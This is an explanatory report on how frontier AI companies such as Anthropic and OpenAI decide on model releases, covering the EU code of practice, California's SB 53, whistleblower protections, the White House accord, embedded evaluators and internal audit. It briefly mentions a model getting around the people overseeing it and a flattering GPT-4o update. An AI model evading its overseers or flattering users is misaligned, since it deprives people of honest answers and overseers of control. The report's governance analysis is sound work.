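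The timing of the essay also has an innocent explanation. American rules restrict what a company may say while it is offering shares, and Anthropic cited them in October when it declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times. During those weeks, its lawyers would have found it awkward to approve a long essay on the dangers of its products and the need for new laws. The rules explain why Amodei waited to publish, but not why the hold on general releases followed so soon after a launch.

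Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. This isn't good evidence that investors approved, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, which forced many funds to buy it.

### Safety staff prevailing, or pressures that agreed

No published account of the four decisions describes an argument between safety staff and people who wanted to sell more, so outsiders can't confirm that safety staff repeatedly won such arguments. They know the outcomes and Amodei's explanations. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

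The limited release of Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence for this reading. Anthropic had a capable product, no government had ordered it to wait, and its policy probably didn't require it to. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution, since an attack carried out with Mythos could have ruined its reputation. But a business that cared only about revenue would probably have tried a filtered public version sooner.

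The other reading is that commercial, security and government pressures all pushed towards the same decisions. This is plainly true of the Fable 5 suspension, when Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with, and it also explains much of what happened later. Before June, a weak misuse filter was mainly a safety problem, but after June, Anthropic could lose its best public product overnight because of one, so a sales manager now had a good reason to support waiting for better classifiers. Protecting the weights has an obvious business purpose, because they are Anthropic's most valuable asset and a thief could copy them. The summer pauses limited the company's exposure to lawsuits from organisations whose systems its models might enter.

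Alignment work fits this explanation less well. Anthropic could have secured its clusters and improved its filters without spending the delay on making the next model behave better. Better behaviour has commercial value, as OpenAI found when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that alone seems less likely to justify postponing a training run by six weeks when competitors are close behind. Safety staff may also have influenced decisions that suited the business. For example, a security researcher who wanted a delay could have argued for it by pointing to the cost of a stolen model.

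thezvi has a mixed view of Anthropic's record. In his account, the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its hand forced in ways that aren't obvious from outside. This seems closer to the evidence than either reading applied to all four decisions.

How far the November measures set Anthropic back depends mostly on how long they last. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. At that pace its next major model would have been due on 27 December, so a hold announced on 30 November could last almost four weeks before customers noticed an unusual gap. A six-week training delay matters more if Anthropic's lead is only about three months, although the smaller experiments that continue will make up some of the lost time.

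A longer delay would be a harder test for Anthropic because it would hurt the business much more than the first six weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the latest ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic's security and alignment work is unfinished in January. The company would then have to keep paying for its computing contracts while competitors catch up or move ahead, and this time it could not attribute the delay to a government order.

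## What laws, accords and outside proposals require of the decision process

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mostly wrote the rules they followed in these cases, and they could change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Since 2025, the European Union, American states and the White House have also begun to set requirements, through a code of practice, laws and a voluntary accord respectively. These leave the go/no-go decision with the company. They mainly require it to establish who is responsible, record its reasons and let somebody check its work.

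### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced models on the European market. Companies can meet those duties by following the Code of Practice or by showing that they comply in another way. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, if necessary by recalling a model.

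The code's chapter on severe risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility into four parts:

- Oversight. A committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages the risks.
- Ownership. The executives whose work creates the risks, such as the heads of research and product, manage them and delegate parts of the job to the managers below them.
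- Support and monitoring. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance. A head of internal audit, or someone equivalent, tells the board whether the whole arrangement works, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

A company that does all this counts by default as having allocated responsibility properly. The rule about the monitoring executive matters most in a dispute, because a head of research who wants to start a training run can't also check whether the run is safe. The board must also oversee whether everyone with these responsibilities has enough staff, money, information and computing power.

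Before a company accepts a risk, the code requires it to define measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to justify how it uses them to decide what is acceptable. The company must also leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model, new abilities appear later or people get around the safeguards. The code doesn't prescribe a size for the margin. A 20 percent margin would have lowered Anthropic's limit in the trial of Claude Opus 4 from 2.8 to 2.24. The model's result of 2.53 would then have exceeded the limit, and executives would not have had to judge separately that it was too close.

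If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. If necessary, it must restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. But the code has no procedure for a disagreement between the owners of a risk and the executive who monitors them, and it doesn't give that executive a veto.

The company must also send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must justify accepting the risk and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether governments or outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company can redact only what national security law requires. If OpenAI followed the code for GPT-6 Astra, the AI Office may know more than the public about how the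 company approved the model.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to make good use of such reports. The experts who led the chapter's drafting expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but still wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They warned that the existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

### State laws in America

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its duties fall on developers of the largest models with revenues above $500 million a year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that these developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they:

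- review risk assessments and safeguards when they decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them
- manage the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the people overseeing it
- make sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these procedures

The law requires a company to follow its published framework, but doesn't prescribe who should decide or require an outside audit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Making a company's promises legally binding gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague. For example, it would be hard to prove that Google had bypassed its "appropriate governance function", which it hasn't identified. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30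 days.

The fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the penalty.

SB 53 has stricter requirements for internal use, which companies have mostly kept private. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Lawmakers removed a requirement to make these assessments public, so the summaries are confidential. Officials, but not outside researchers, can therefore ask why a company's account has changed since the last quarter.

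A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. If this rule had existed in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to fall under it, Google could not have waited three weeks to publish its model card. The law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but Google would have had trouble claiming that exemption for an app open to free users.

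New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups it with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Amodei thinks transparency is no longer enough. He wants qualified third parties to be required to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wants a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model that poses an unacceptable risk, as the Federal Aviation Administration can keep an aircraft out of service. Safety staff would then need to convince the agency, as well as their chief executive, that a model was too dangerous.

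### Legal protection for employees

An employee who thinks an approval was wrong often has to choose between keeping quiet and risking their job. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but doesn't have to be right.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who reported a concern each month on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer, the company doesn't have to share it with that officer, but the law doesn't clearly forbid this. A clear prohibition would be better at Meta, where all reports under its framework go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director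 of Alignment and Risk, among others.

SB 53 also sets the burden of proof in a lawsuit over retaliation. Suppose a safety tester reports a hidden danger to the attorney general and loses her job a month later. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. These rules put her in a much stronger position than Roger Boisjoly was in at Thiokol, but they concern her job, not whether the launch goes ahead.

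The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, so it did not protect Anthropic's roughly 50,000 users of contractor platforms, even though some could have noticed that the biological weapons filters were off.

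The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators. This matters because OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't claim to know whether the firings were justified, but he thinks they could make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators.

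The European code's examples of a healthy risk culture also include not retaliating against people who inform the authorities, and staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Survey answers would help a board interpret an unused reporting channel, which could mean that all is well or that everyone is afraid to use it. The experts who led the drafting thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers left gaps, and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for them.

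### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from entering other people's systems.
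2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

With the fourth layer in place, OpenAI's directors would not have depended mainly on Altman for news of safety approvals in 2022.

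The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what it may see. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, a company could meet its commitment by hiring a firm to check one safeguard for a week.

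### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei had made a more specific promise on 12 September, when he committed Anthropic to admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman then made the same pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, which is too late to catch something like the Hugging Face breach. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can learn about those procedures from the model alone.

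On 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, followed a month later. The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI differ considerably, although each sends six people:

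| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records for an agreed set of questions |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
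| Publishing | No approval needed; redactions only in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information; employees' statements need confirmation |
| If the company removes too much | METR can object in public | Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions |

Anthropic's categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic is careful about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR staff on other projects with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

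METR's freedom to publish is new. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, the participants had approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom and access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but have less access than METR. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

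OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

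Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the people involved and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the published terms support much of its account. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be the most important point about the decision process.

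Transluce will first spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organisations then intend to work together for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also receive information on how test results inform release decisions. That information could show whether a poor result had ever changed a decision, though Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

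OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro. The assessments may well satisfy the accord, which requires much less access than Altman promised.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often organise such checks into three lines of defence. The first line is the people who own a risk because their work creates it. The second advises and checks them. The third, internal audit, examines both and reports to the board. In a bank, a loan officer belongs to the first line and a credit-risk department to the second. An auditor might pick 50 loans and check whether the officer and the department followed the rules.

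The governance researcher Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). The heads of research and product teams would form the first line, specialists in risk, law and compliance the second, and internal auditors the third. He argued that this could close gaps where each group assumes another is handling a risk, and help the board oversee the executives. The four responsibilities in the European code follow much the same pattern, with the board committee above the three lines.

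In a later article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argued for the third line, internal audit. Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of its senior managers. They can find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He acknowledged that audit adds friction, that executives can capture it, and that its value depends on whether auditors can recognise bad practices.

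An ordinary auditor could have caught some of the failures in 2025 and 2026 by testing what the companies did rather than what their policies promised. Anthropic's filters were off on its contractors' platforms for about 11 months. An auditor could have asked for a list of every place where people used the models and sent a forbidden test question to each. At OpenAI, an auditor could have staged a false alarm before 20 September and timed how long staff took to stop a run.

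#### Where the two companies are weakest

Neither company describes its roles in these terms, so the following comparison is only approximate:

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the risk | Chief executive; leaders of research and product | Chief executive; leaders of research and product |
| Checks the owners | Safety Advisory Group; head of safety | Responsible Scaling Officer; staff who criticise Risk Reports |
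| Audits both | No internal auditor named in its safety framework; outside assessors with narrow questions | No internal auditor named in its scaling policy; a yearly outside check of procedures; METR |
| Oversees them all | Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The third line is the weakest at both companies. OpenAI's assessors can give the public useful information about its models, but no outsider currently appears to be responsible for checking whether the company followed its own release procedure. Anthropic does better, because one outside party checks its procedures each year and METR can investigate much more freely. But these reviewers are not a permanent audit department, and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily.

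The second line also has weaknesses. Under the European code, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety would not qualify as the person who monitors the risk, though the head of safety under her might if the post is senior enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has real power through sharing in final approval, but is therefore also partly responsible for decisions that an auditor would later have to question.

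A board committee could fix much of this by hiring an internal auditor whom only the committee can dismiss. The auditor would need to see the advisers' recommendations and any dissent before the executives summarised them. Anthropic would have less to change because it already sends its board the internal criticism of each Risk Report.

### Whether such checks change decisions

A sceptic can object that formal roles don't necessarily give anyone the power to stop a release. A company could appoint a risk officer, an auditor and a committee, receive warnings from all three and release the model anyway. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive and did so in 2023, but he was reinstated less than a week later.

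The objection is right about roles that only advise, and most of the requirements in the European code and the accord go no further than such roles. But written reports are still useful. Executives who have read a clear warning can't later claim ignorance, and under SB 53 a large developer that makes a materially false statement about following its framework risks a penalty unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. An auditor's report would also have given OpenAI's old board something to show the staff. Records work best when someone also has the right to stop the release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now does.

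Another objection is that outsiders know too little to judge a frontier company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports his view. According to Mother Jones, its three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

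More people and time would help, and Krell himself would rather have the METR arrangement than not. But an auditor doesn't need to read everything. If six people choose 30 decisions at random and trace each from the first test result to the final approval, they may find a common fault quickly. When a fault affects one decision in ten, a sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9³⁰). For a fault in one decision in a thousand, the chance is only 3 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at finding recurring faults than a single catastrophic mistake. It also works only if the auditors choose the sample, which is why control over access matters so much in the dispute about OpenAI.

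The remaining objection is that review slows urgent fixes. If users find a way around a safeguard, engineers shouldn't have to wait days for a committee to meet. The European code partly allows for this. A company acting in good faith can send the AI Office its full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends a shorter one with its reasons for proceeding. An internal auditor would normally examine a fix afterwards, so the audit would not delay it.

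Companies can also set stricter rules for changes that give a model more freedom than for changes that only restrict it. Staff could switch off a feature at once and explain later, but would need approval to switch it back on. The two kinds of change aren't always easy to tell apart. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it restored an earlier version that was also too flattering, and a review soon after the emergency might have caught that. Withdrawing a model can also harm users, such as a hospital that relies on it to find flaws in its software. An engineer on duty may have to accept that harm for a night, but somebody with more time and information should decide whether to keep the model offline.
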